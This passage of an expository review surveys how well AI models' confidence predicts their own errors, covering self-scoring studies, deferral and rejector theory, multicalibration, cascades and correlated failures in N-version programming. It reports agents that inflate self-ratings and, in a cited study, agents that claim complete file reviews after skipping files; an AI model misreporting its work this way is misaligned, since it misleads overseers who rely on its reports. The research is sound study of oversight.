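The newer models were still overconfident on average, though a simple rescaling reduced the calibration error for all of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence barely distinguished its correct judgements of individual steps from its incorrect ones (AUROC 0.53). Rescaling gave all of those judgements nearly the same confidence, and the calibration error fell to 0.0003. Like a constant predictor, the rescaled scores were almost perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to ask for help.

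Some recent models overestimate their own work, and others underestimate it. In a preliminary study within *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from their compiled versions and then scored their own work out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points above the percentage of hidden tests they passed, and their ratings had little correlation with the results. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 points too low. But when rebuilding the programming language PHP, it and Sol both guessed about 70, and the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

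*rTaste* (2026) found a similar split among research agents that designed experiments and forecast a specified result of each. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. The forecasts were still more accurate than a simple base rate, with an average squared error of 0.192 against 0.240. But the same model did about as well when it read only the source paper and the written plans, so designing an experiment gave an agent no measurable advantage in predicting its result. This is indirect evidence about deferral, because the agents forecast experimental results rather than their own mistakes.

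### Does confidence fall when a task goes wrong?

Seeing part of a run did little to help the agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues recognise failure. The estimating agent was shown the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. Confidence fell during the run on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell on successful tasks too. Average confidence on successful and failed tasks stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (by 0.46) than on those it failed (by 0.38).

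By the last checkpoint, Claude was no longer overconfident. Its average forecast was 17%, below its true success rate of 27%, but its AUROC had fallen from 0.62 to 0.52. A developer who asked for an alert whenever confidence fell would have received one on nearly every task. Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in several models. They asked the working agent itself to estimate its chance of success after every tool call, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software issues. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their ranking of tasks by chance of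 success. Then it slowly rose on the tasks they failed as well, and the ranking became worse than it was at the start. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Confidence may have risen in one study and fallen in the other because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a new agent that was reading the work in progress. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this is a guess.

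Yang and colleagues' robot tasks show how a mistaken belief about the work can raise a model's confidence. In some runs, the simulator made an action fail without an error message. After one such failure, a piece of bread fell to the floor. The model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible and its hunger level had not changed. Across all eight models, confidence in eventual success rose on average after false reports of progress, though by less than after true ones. When a false report led a model to revise its forecast, expected completion rose by 31 points and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27. We would expect this pattern if the argument for a common cause were right, though the evidence is observational.

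High AUROC figures for estimates made during a task can be misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that failed attempts tend to last longer than successful ones, so a score that declines with every step can rank attempts well without reflecting anything about the agent. The untrained 7-billion-parameter agent in that study reached an AUROC of about 0.79 when the researchers pooled estimates from all steps. But when it always chose its most probable output, its estimate before the first step was exactly 0.50 on every task. Forecasts made before a task begins, like those on the robot tasks, avoid this problem.

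### Where the confident errors fall

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether 9,852 pieces of text contained a particular kind of error. Five were decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, is a general language model that stated its own probabilities.

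GPT-6 Sol had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 88% of its judgements, and these contained 69% of its mistakes. The other 12% of judgements contained the remaining 31%. Sending those 12% to a human would therefore catch about two and a half times as many mistakes as sending a random 12%, but would still miss more than two thirds of the model's mistakes.

GPT-6 Luna made 47% of its mistakes at that level of confidence, and the other four decision models made between 10% and 30% of theirs. The five models' AUROCs, averaged over the kinds of error, were between 0.67 and 0.73. Liu and colleagues found that confidence was somewhat informative about every kind of error in every model, but least informative about errors in judging whether a text had followed its instructions.

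Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, checked 20 models for whether their confidence was usable at all. Each model answered 524 questions, and for each answer chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The screen looks at how often a model keeps its answers and whether the kept ones are more often right. It passed fourteen models, and these had an average AUROC of 0.62. It left three undecided and failed three:

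- Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, and those were no more accurate than the ones it withdrew.
- Qwen 80B Think withdrew only five answers in total.
- DeepSeek-R1 kept mostly wrong answers and withdrew mostly right ones. Its AUROC was 0.03.

In the last case, R1 could evidently separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because its AUROC of 0.03 becomes 0.97 when the scale is reversed. It may have misread what "keep" and "withdraw" meant, so this is probably not a failure of self-knowledge. A system that followed R1's choices would still have acted on the errors and deferred the correct answers.

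Passing the screen gives limited reassurance. Each of the fourteen models had an AUROC below 0.55 in at least one subject area. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best overall score, scored 0.97 on tests of executive function but only 0.49 on tests of planning for future actions. The screen and the AUROC also measure nearly the same thing, and Cacioli used the same questions for both. When he screened the models on half the questions and tested them on the other half, the difference between the groups shrank but never disappeared.

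*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) also found differences between subjects. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics after it answered, but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic puzzles. AUROC also rose in the other four comparisons, mostly by a little, so the drop on SWE-bench Pro is not a general rule.

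Translating the questions into Marathi, a language of western India, changed calibration only slightly. But on 201 questions about local events, written by native speakers, the AUROC before answering was only 0.52 for GPT and 0.56 for Claude. Models may be worst at recognising what they don't know on topics least covered in their training data, though Kale cautions that the local questions differed from the translated ones in other ways.

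Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by type and found the highest confidence in answers with invented facts, where it averaged 84% before answering and 76% after. This result is partly circular, because the category was defined as answers in which the model made something up "confidently".

### From confidence to decisions

Even a moderately good ranking can be useful if a model acts on it. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for each accepted contract it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed, and it learned the outcome before the next offer. Half of the contracts were within its ability, so accepting all of them, or a random selection, would earn nothing on average.

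GPT-4.1 went on accepting too many contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not improve. It could already distinguish good contracts from bad ones to some extent, but high confidence had led it to accept both. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. This is the best evidence for self-judged deferral, because it shows that a few failures with clear feedback can make a model use information it already had. However, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Barkan and colleagues had also switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that they could not solve a task before predicting whether they would succeed.

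After allowing for each model's attitude to risk, Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational given their inflated estimates. That allowance can hide large differences between models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these differences in eight models, which predicted recorded human decisions such as loan approvals and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. The researchers gave the models a hint whose stated accuracy varied from case to case. A model's implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which it escalates half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, meaning that the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

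Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, judging by how often they escalated without the hint. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini underestimated theirs in most conditions. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some judgements of toxic comments.

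Instructions helped when the model also had room to reason. GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 87% of cases, instead of 65%, when it was told that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation and was allowed to think at greater length. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on worked cost calculations brought it to 100%, even on a type of decision absent from its training. But those calculations used the accuracy figure given in the hint. Without the hint, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. Even that score may overstate its ability, since the training covered mistakes costing up to 50 times as much as an escalation, and at such high ratios escalating is nearly always right. The training taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong, which requires training on actual outcomes.

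Some current models decline when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a test of factual knowledge on which Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. When the two best Gemini 4 models didn't answer a question correctly, they gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise declined or hedged. But this measure doesn't penalise a model for declining questions it could have answered, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8% on it.

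Agents are less forthcoming about unfinished work. The Tara Research Team, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent didn't read every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs its final message claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that really had. An agent's record normally includes the commands it has run, so many of these omissions probably had little to do with misjudged ability. A developer who relies on the agent to report problems may miss some even when the agent has the relevant information.

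### Asking for help too late

An agent can also lack the information it needs to recognise that it will fail. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. The agent could ask for help from a second agent that had trained on levels where the coin's position varied.

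Trinh and colleagues tried five ways of estimating the agent's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to its possible moves. All five worked better than never asking for help. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to help. A detector that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal representation of the screen did only as well as asking at random.

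Trinh and colleagues also trained two policies directly on the test levels to see how much better an agent could do, though this wouldn't be possible in most real uses. At every step, each policy decided whether the agent or its helper should move. The policy given the screen image chose the helper on 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and on none without one. The policy given only the agent's internal representation chose the helper on 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% without one. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because it could win during training by running right. Even so, the second policy far outperformed every method based on the agent's own uncertainty. It had learned to choose the helper near ledges, where many of the coins happened to lie.

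## When can a second predictor know more about a model's errors than the model does?

What a second predictor can add depends on its inputs, as with the two policies in Trinh and colleagues' video game. A small example shows how much the inputs matter.

Suppose a coding agent attempts 1,000 tasks, reports a confidence of 0.9 on every one and gets 900 right. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but 200 of the tasks involve an old payment module, where only 58% of the agent's patches work.

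| | Payment module | Other code | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Agent's confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | 116 (58%) | 784 (98%) | 900 (90%) |
| Wrong | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The agent's confidence is the same for all of these tasks, so it can't be used to rank them. A rejector that receives the file names can pick out the payment tasks. Deferring those 200 catches 84 of the 100 errors, whereas deferring 200 at random would catch about 20. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.86. If a review costs 1 unit and a faulty patch costs 4, the total cost falls from 400 units to 264, even though 116 of the 200 reviews are unnecessary.

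Now suppose the rejector receives only the length of each bug report, and length is unrelated to both the module and the agent's errors. The rejector will predict those errors no better than chance, however many past errors it trains on.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found such a case in answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They started with a score for each answer's chance of being right, which they had already corrected topic by topic. Among computer-security answers that scored between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average score was about 76% in both groups.

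### Predicting the actor's loss

In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) worked out when a second predictor can improve on a model's own estimate of its errors. Their theory covers predictions with two possible outcomes. For the coding agent, let y be 1 if a patch works and 0 if it fails, and let p be the agent's confidence that it works. The squared loss is (y − p)², so at a confidence of 0.9 it is 0.01 if the patch works and 0.81 if it fails.

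*Loss prediction* is the task of forecasting this loss for each case. The agent's confidence already implies a forecast. A confidence of 90% implies an average loss of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and a confidence of p implies p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues call this forecast the *self-entropy predictor* and use it as the baseline. In the example, it is right on average but wrong for both groups of tasks, because the true average loss is 0.346 on the payment module and 0.026 elsewhere. The *advantage* of a second predictor is the baseline's average squared error minus its own. A predictor that forecasts 0.346 and 0.026 for the two groups has an advantage of about 0.016.

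In calibration theory, the agent violates *multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires confidence to match the actual rate of being right within each of many groups, which may overlap. To measure violations, we choose a collection of weighting functions c, average (y − p) × c over all cases for each function, and take the largest absolute value. With a weight of 1 on every task, the agent's average is 0, so it passes the ordinary test. With a weight of 1 on payment tasks and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.2 × (0.58 − 0.9) = −0.064. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that calibration alone doesn't guarantee a low loss, but multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups gives strong guarantees.

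Gollakota and colleagues arrange loss predictors in a hierarchy by their inputs. Each level in the table includes the inputs of the levels above it, except that the last two levels are alternatives to each other.

| Level | Input in the coding case | Fault that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | The agent's confidence | Ordinary miscalibration |
| Input-aware | The bug report, the project's files and the patch | Miscalibration within groups that these inputs define |
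| Internal representation | The agent's activations while it worked | Miscalibration within groups that the activations define |
| External representation | Another model's features, or a developer's notes | Miscalibration within groups that the agent's own inputs may not reveal |

A predictor that receives only the actor's confidence does not help in the two-group example. It can help if the actor's scores rank cases backwards, as DeepSeek-R1's choices did in Cacioli's test, because it can learn to reverse the ranking.

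A powerful enough predictor could compute everything in the actor's internal representations from the input and the actor itself. These representations are useful to a small predictor that can't repeat the actor's work, such as a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. An external representation can add information that no predictor could compute from the actor's input.

### Why beating the actor means finding a miscalibrated group

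The main theorem states that a second predictor can beat the actor's self-estimate if and only if the actor is miscalibrated on groups that such predictors can identify. Let A be the largest advantage within some family of loss predictors, and let M be the multicalibration error on weighting functions built from the same family. Then

½ A ≤ M ≤ √A′,

where A′ is the largest advantage once the family also includes blends of its members with the self-estimate.

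The reason is a line of algebra. Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and therefore

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

The left side is the error in the actor's forecast of its own loss. On the right, (y − p) is the gap between outcome and confidence, and (1 − 2p) depends only on the confidence. A second predictor can therefore improve on the self-estimate only by forecasting whether the outcome will tend to fall above or below the confidence. If it can do this, the cases where it raises or lowers the estimate form a miscalibrated group. Conversely, anyone who finds a miscalibrated group can build a better loss predictor by adjusting the self-estimate in the right direction for that group.

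In the example, the second predictor raises the estimate by 0.256 on payment tasks and lowers it by 0.064 elsewhere. Turning these changes into weights gives M = 0.016, which lies between the theorem's bounds of 0.008 and 0.128. The bounds are far apart, so a small advantage is weak reassurance. If A′ is 0.01, M could still be as high as 0.1. The result also depends on the chosen family of rejectors. A developer who tried only rejectors based on the length of bug reports would find no fault in the agent.

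Squared loss also has a blind spot at p = 0.5, where the factor (1 − 2p) is zero and the loss is 0.25 whatever happens. An actor that always reports 0.5 therefore forecasts its squared loss perfectly, even if it is right 90% of the time. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots. A rejector trained on whether the actor was right avoids the problem, because the gap between the actual error, 1 − y, and the actor's estimate of it, 1 − p, is p − y, without the factor (1 − 2p).

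Gollakota and colleagues tested the relationship on two public datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on a bank's marketing calls. They trained six types of classifier, measured the calibration error of each on 13 or 15 subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education, and took the worst subgroup's error as the multicalibration error. They then trained four types of loss predictor on the inputs and the classifier's predictions. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the classifier's multicalibration error was higher. For naive Bayes classifiers, support vector machines and decision trees, the advantage was also larger on the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

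These datasets are small tables, and the researchers trained and tested the classifiers on the same task. A general-purpose language model has usually had no training on the outcomes of its work in a particular company's code, so a second predictor may be able to add more information about its errors beyond what its confidence provides.

### Could the actor use the same information?

When a rejector predicts the actor's errors better than the actor's own confidence does, it can also be used to improve that confidence. Fedorova and colleagues describe the standard procedure. For each combination of group and score, it squares the gap between the score and the actual rate of being right, then multiplies by the share of cases in that combination. Where this value is largest, it replaces the score with the actual rate, and it repeats these steps until all the gaps are small.

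In the example, the procedure lowers the confidence on payment tasks from 0.9 to 0.58, then raises it to 0.98 on all other tasks. The average squared loss falls from 0.09 to 0.064. Thresholding the corrected confidence at 0.75 defers the same 200 tasks as the rejector, so the rejector no longer helps.

Gollakota and colleagues apply this reasoning to networks with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for the expected loss. After training, either the loss output is barely better than the self-estimate, or the prediction output could still be improved. They add that a loss output may still help during training by revealing where the predictions go wrong.

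In the theorem, the rejector's advantage comes from information that the actor's confidence does not reflect. The actor's developer could in principle use that information too, which weakens the case for making the rejector a separate model. Even a company that rents its language model can correct the confidence scores outside the model, and a corrected score with a threshold is itself a rejector.

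In Gollakota and colleagues' setting, the prediction is itself a probability, so correcting the probability can change the answer. Correcting a coding agent's confidence doesn't fix its code, though. An agent told that 42% of its payment patches fail still has to write a better patch or ask for help.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the final error only if they carry information about the score's mistakes that the existing groups don't. They had a language model label Qwen's reasoning for properties such as expressing uncertainty, revising an earlier claim or checking a step. Adding groups based on these labels to the topic groups reduced the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on new questions from four benchmarks. The reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics, even though the correction had no access to the topics. The errors apparently depended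 on how the model reasoned as well as on the topic.

Qwen had written this reasoning itself, so the gain didn't come from outside information. But Fedorova and colleagues mention that one could instead give the reasoning to the model that scores the answers. Their result therefore shows that the original score didn't reflect useful signs in the text, but it doesn't show that Qwen was unable to use them.

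Correcting a model group by group also requires holding back labelled examples, which leaves fewer to train it. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmarks on which simpler calibration methods produced better multicalibration than splitting the data this way.

The actor can't correct itself with information it never receives. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network trained on images from several hospitals to screen X-rays. A hospital that uses it may also have the patient's medical history and a doctor's observations. Even if the network is well calibrated on every group that the images could define, it may be badly calibrated on a simple group such as patients with a previous lung operation. A small rejector that sees this extra information could then catch errors that the network can't detect. Records of the actor's past errors may give a rejector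 a similar advantage, because the actor's developer might never have had them.

### What keeps a ranking from being perfect

If the agent in the example submits 800 of its 1,000 patches, 90% of those submitted will be right if they are chosen at random, 98% if they are chosen by file name, and 100% if they are chosen by a perfect ordering. File names therefore close eight of the ten percentage points between random and perfect selection. Closing the other two requires some way to separate the 16 errors from the 784 successes among the patches outside the payment module.

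Rabanser and Papernot divide this shortfall from a perfect ordering into five sources.

| Source | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | The input leaves the right answer uncertain | Nothing, without new inputs |
| Approximation error | The model is too limited to learn the best rule | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | The score places likely failures above likely successes | Ensembles, or scores learned from richer features |
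| Statistical noise | A finite sample gives inexact thresholds and error rates | More validation data |
| Optimisation and shift | Training was imperfect, or the new cases differ from the training data | Better training, and data from the conditions of use |

The shortfall is provably at most the sum of the five sources. Engineers can't attribute an exact share to each source because the sources interact. For example, a more capable model often also ranks its answers better.

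A rejector that leaves the actor unchanged mainly addresses the ranking error. Rescaling the actor's confidence can't fix that error because it leaves the cases in the same order, as with the ten tax patches.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it acts on the model's raw scores for all the possible answers. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three possible answers, where one case has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The model's confidence in its top answer is 0.576 in the first case and 0.512 in the second. After dividing the raw scores by 3, the confidences are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case now ranks higher. This reordering can't happen with only two possible answers, and with more it requires an unusual combination of scores.

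Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict an image classifier's errors from its internal features, using images held out from the classifier's training. They tracked how the network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence changed as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of photographs, the advantage hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, it grew considerably for single classifiers, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near its starting value for ensembles of five. On photographs of car models it grew even more, again except for ensembles. Internal features therefore held information about errors that a single classifier's confidence did not. However, the curves show only the change since the first round of training, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the advantage was zero.

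A model is not necessarily close to the perfect ordering when no second predictor can beat its confidence, though they conclude that it is. Weak predictors may fail to beat even a bad confidence score, as the length of bug reports did. And after the agent's confidence has been corrected to 0.98 and 0.58, no rejector with the same inputs can improve on it, yet 16 of the 800 accepted patches are still wrong.

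In a smaller test on language models, Rabanser and Papernot divided exam questions by how much people and language models agreed on them. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the shortfall averaged over all levels of coverage was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. They attribute the difference to irreducible noise. But most exam questions have a settled answer, so many of the "noisy" questions may have been too hard for a small model. If so, a rejector with more knowledge could still recognise some of the errors.

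### A rejector that no confidence threshold can imitate

An actor may also be unable to express where it is unreliable. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, illustrate this with a classifier that divides a line at one point. The version in their *Boosting with Abstention* has these labels along the line:

\+ + + + + − − − − − − − − − + − + −

The best dividing point lies between the first five pluses and the minuses that follow. The classifier's confidence is the distance from that point. The last four labels alternate, so the classifier gets half of them wrong, yet it is most confident there because those examples are farthest from the dividing point.

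Suppose the labels are evenly spaced. A confidence threshold high enough to reject the first of the two errors would also reject all 14 points that the classifier reliably gets right. The AUROC is 0.09, far worse than chance. A rejector with its own dividing point can reject only the last four labels, which is worthwhile whenever the penalty for a rejection is less than half the penalty for an error.

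This rejector is no more complex than the classifier and uses the same input. It succeeds because it has its own boundary, whereas the confidence threshold has to reuse the classifier's. Cortes and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the classifier outputs the true probability of each label. It would then give the last four labels a probability of 0.5, and a threshold on its confidence would reject exactly the right cases. So the example shows the limits of a simple classifier. A large neural network could represent the noisy region, but its training might not lead it to do so.

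*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends the argument to integrated rejectors, which treat "defer" as an extra answer. In its example, the points fill a disc. One straight line cuts off a region where the labels are random, and another separates the two labels in the rest. A linear classifier with a separate linear rejector solves this problem perfectly. A linear model with "defer" as a third answer can't, because it defers when that answer scores higher than both others, which produces a bent boundary where the problem needs a straight one. More complex functions would remove this limitation too. On three image datasets, Mao and colleagues found that training a classifier first and a rejector afterwards consistently beat the leading methods that add an extra answer.

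### When plain confidence is enough

Research on cascades gives the clearest conditions under which a learned rejector is unnecessary. A cascade first runs a model that needs little compute, then passes some cases to one that needs more. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best rule for passing cases on is the one from learning to defer. Under this rule, the cascade passes a case on when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than c, the penalty for using the second model, measured in errors. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the same kind of rule for any fixed classifier and expert, in terms of their expected losses.

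The first model's chance of being right is enough to decide when to defer if sorting cases by it also sorts them by this difference. That happens, for instance, when the second model is equally reliable on every case. But suppose the coding agent has a 0.6 chance of being right on each of two patches, one to the tax code and one to the encryption code, and the reviewer would settle the first correctly 95% of the time but the second only 65% of the time. Deferring gains 0.35 on the tax patch and 0.05 on the encryption patch, so if c is 0.25, the agent should defer only the tax patch. A threshold on the agent's confidence would defer both patches or neither.

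This condition concerns the first model's true chance of being right, which may differ from the confidence it reports. In the two-group example, if the reviewer is equally reliable on every case, the true probabilities of 0.98 and 0.58 are enough to decide correctly when to defer, but the agent's reported confidence of 0.9 is not.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the theory with image classifiers. In one experiment, the first model recognised all kinds of objects and the second specialised in dogs. Deferring whenever the first model's confidence was low sent the specialist many images of other things. A small network given only the first model's probabilities for every category learned to send mostly dogs, which gave higher accuracy for the same number of deferrals. Learned rules did better too when the labels for some categories were random, because they stopped deferring cases that neither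 model could get right. They also helped when categories were rare in training but common in testing.

When the second model was a good generalist, the learned rules offered little or no gain over plain confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that a rule based on the first model's output can improve on confidence only if that output helps predict where the second model is reliable. Otherwise, the rule can do no better than treat the second model's reliability as constant, which makes it equivalent to plain confidence. A learned rule can also overfit. When the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict, and even a small rejector, with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, fitted its training cases well but failed on new ones.

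## Do separately built systems fail on the same inputs?

The dog specialist in Jitkrittum and colleagues' cascade was useful because it was right about images that the first model got wrong. Likewise, a rejector lets fewer errors through only if it catches some that the actor's own confidence misses. Building the rejector separately doesn't guarantee this, because systems built by different people can still fail on the same inputs.

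### A test for decorrelation

Suppose the coding agent makes 100 errors and asks for a review on 40 of them because its confidence is low. The other 60 are confident errors. A rejector flags 60 of the 100. The developer reviews a patch if either the agent or the rejector flags it. How many errors go unreviewed depends on which 60 the rejector flags.

| Which errors the rejector flags | Confident errors caught (of 60) | Other errors caught (of 40) | Errors that get through |
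|---|---|---|---|
| The same share of both kinds | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| The 40 that the agent flags, plus 20 more | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the confident errors | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A rejector shows *decorrelation* if it misses the actor's confident errors no more often than the actor's other errors. The first rejector misses 40% of each kind, so it just meets this standard. The second misses 67% of the confident errors and none of the others. All three catch 60% of the errors overall, so their overall catch rates don't distinguish them.

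A rejector that flagged every patch would also pass this test, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of unnecessary reviews constant. The comparison also needs many errors, because with only 60 confident errors and 40 others, chance alone could make two equal catch rates appear to differ by about 20 percentage points.

### How often two systems fail together

Write p₁ and p₂ for the error rates of two systems, and ρ for the correlation between their errors. The correlation is the amount by which joint failures exceed p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two systems' errors. Rearranging gives

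P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The total can't exceed min(p₁, p₂), because two systems can't fail together more often than the better one fails.

If the agent fails on 10% of tasks and a second system fails on 5%, both would fail on 0.5% of tasks if their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both fail on about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which they reach at a correlation of 0.69 rather than 1 because their error rates differ. A correlation that looks moderate can therefore mean that the agent fails on every task the second system fails on.

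The formula also applies to the test for decorrelation. Of the agent's 100 errors, its confidence misses 60% and the rejector misses 40%. If these misses were independent, both would miss 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the errors. At most, both could miss 40%. The first two rows of the table show these cases, with 24 and 40 errors getting through.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system adopts the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 runs, two of them will fail together about three times in a million runs. The main obstacle was the cost of writing the program several times. Language models have removed much of that cost, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version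 programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

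Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the expected number, given each program's failure rate, would be about 126. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with an expected number of less than one.

In one pair, the failures overlapped as much as possible. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. If these failures had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed on the same input in a million tests. But version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 got wrong, so it could never have supplied the right answer when version 8 was wrong.

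Some of the overlap came from a shared misunderstanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer considered only one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. The same could be true of a coding agent's patches, since a patch normally passes the project's tests before anyone reviews it.

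The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to others. They also don't conclude that extra versions are useless. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, though researchers disagree about how much more reliable.

### Why difficulty alone correlates failures

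Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers share no misunderstanding. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this happens when some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the chance that a version by a randomly chosen team fails on it. Two teams work independently, so the chance that both their versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

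P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so the first term is what independence would predict. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero, so even programs written by teams that never communicate will fail together more often than independence predicts. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* stresses that this problem grows with the variation in difficulty.

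Suppose 90% of coding tasks are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 41%, so the average failure rate is 5%. If two separately built agents have these failure rates and fail independently within each group, both will fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7% of tasks. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all tasks. The difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.30 between their failures. The second agent is right on 66% of the tasks that the first gets wrong, compared with 95% if their failures were independent across all tasks.

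More teams of the same kind won't remove this overlap, but teams that use different methods may. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input for two methods, the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

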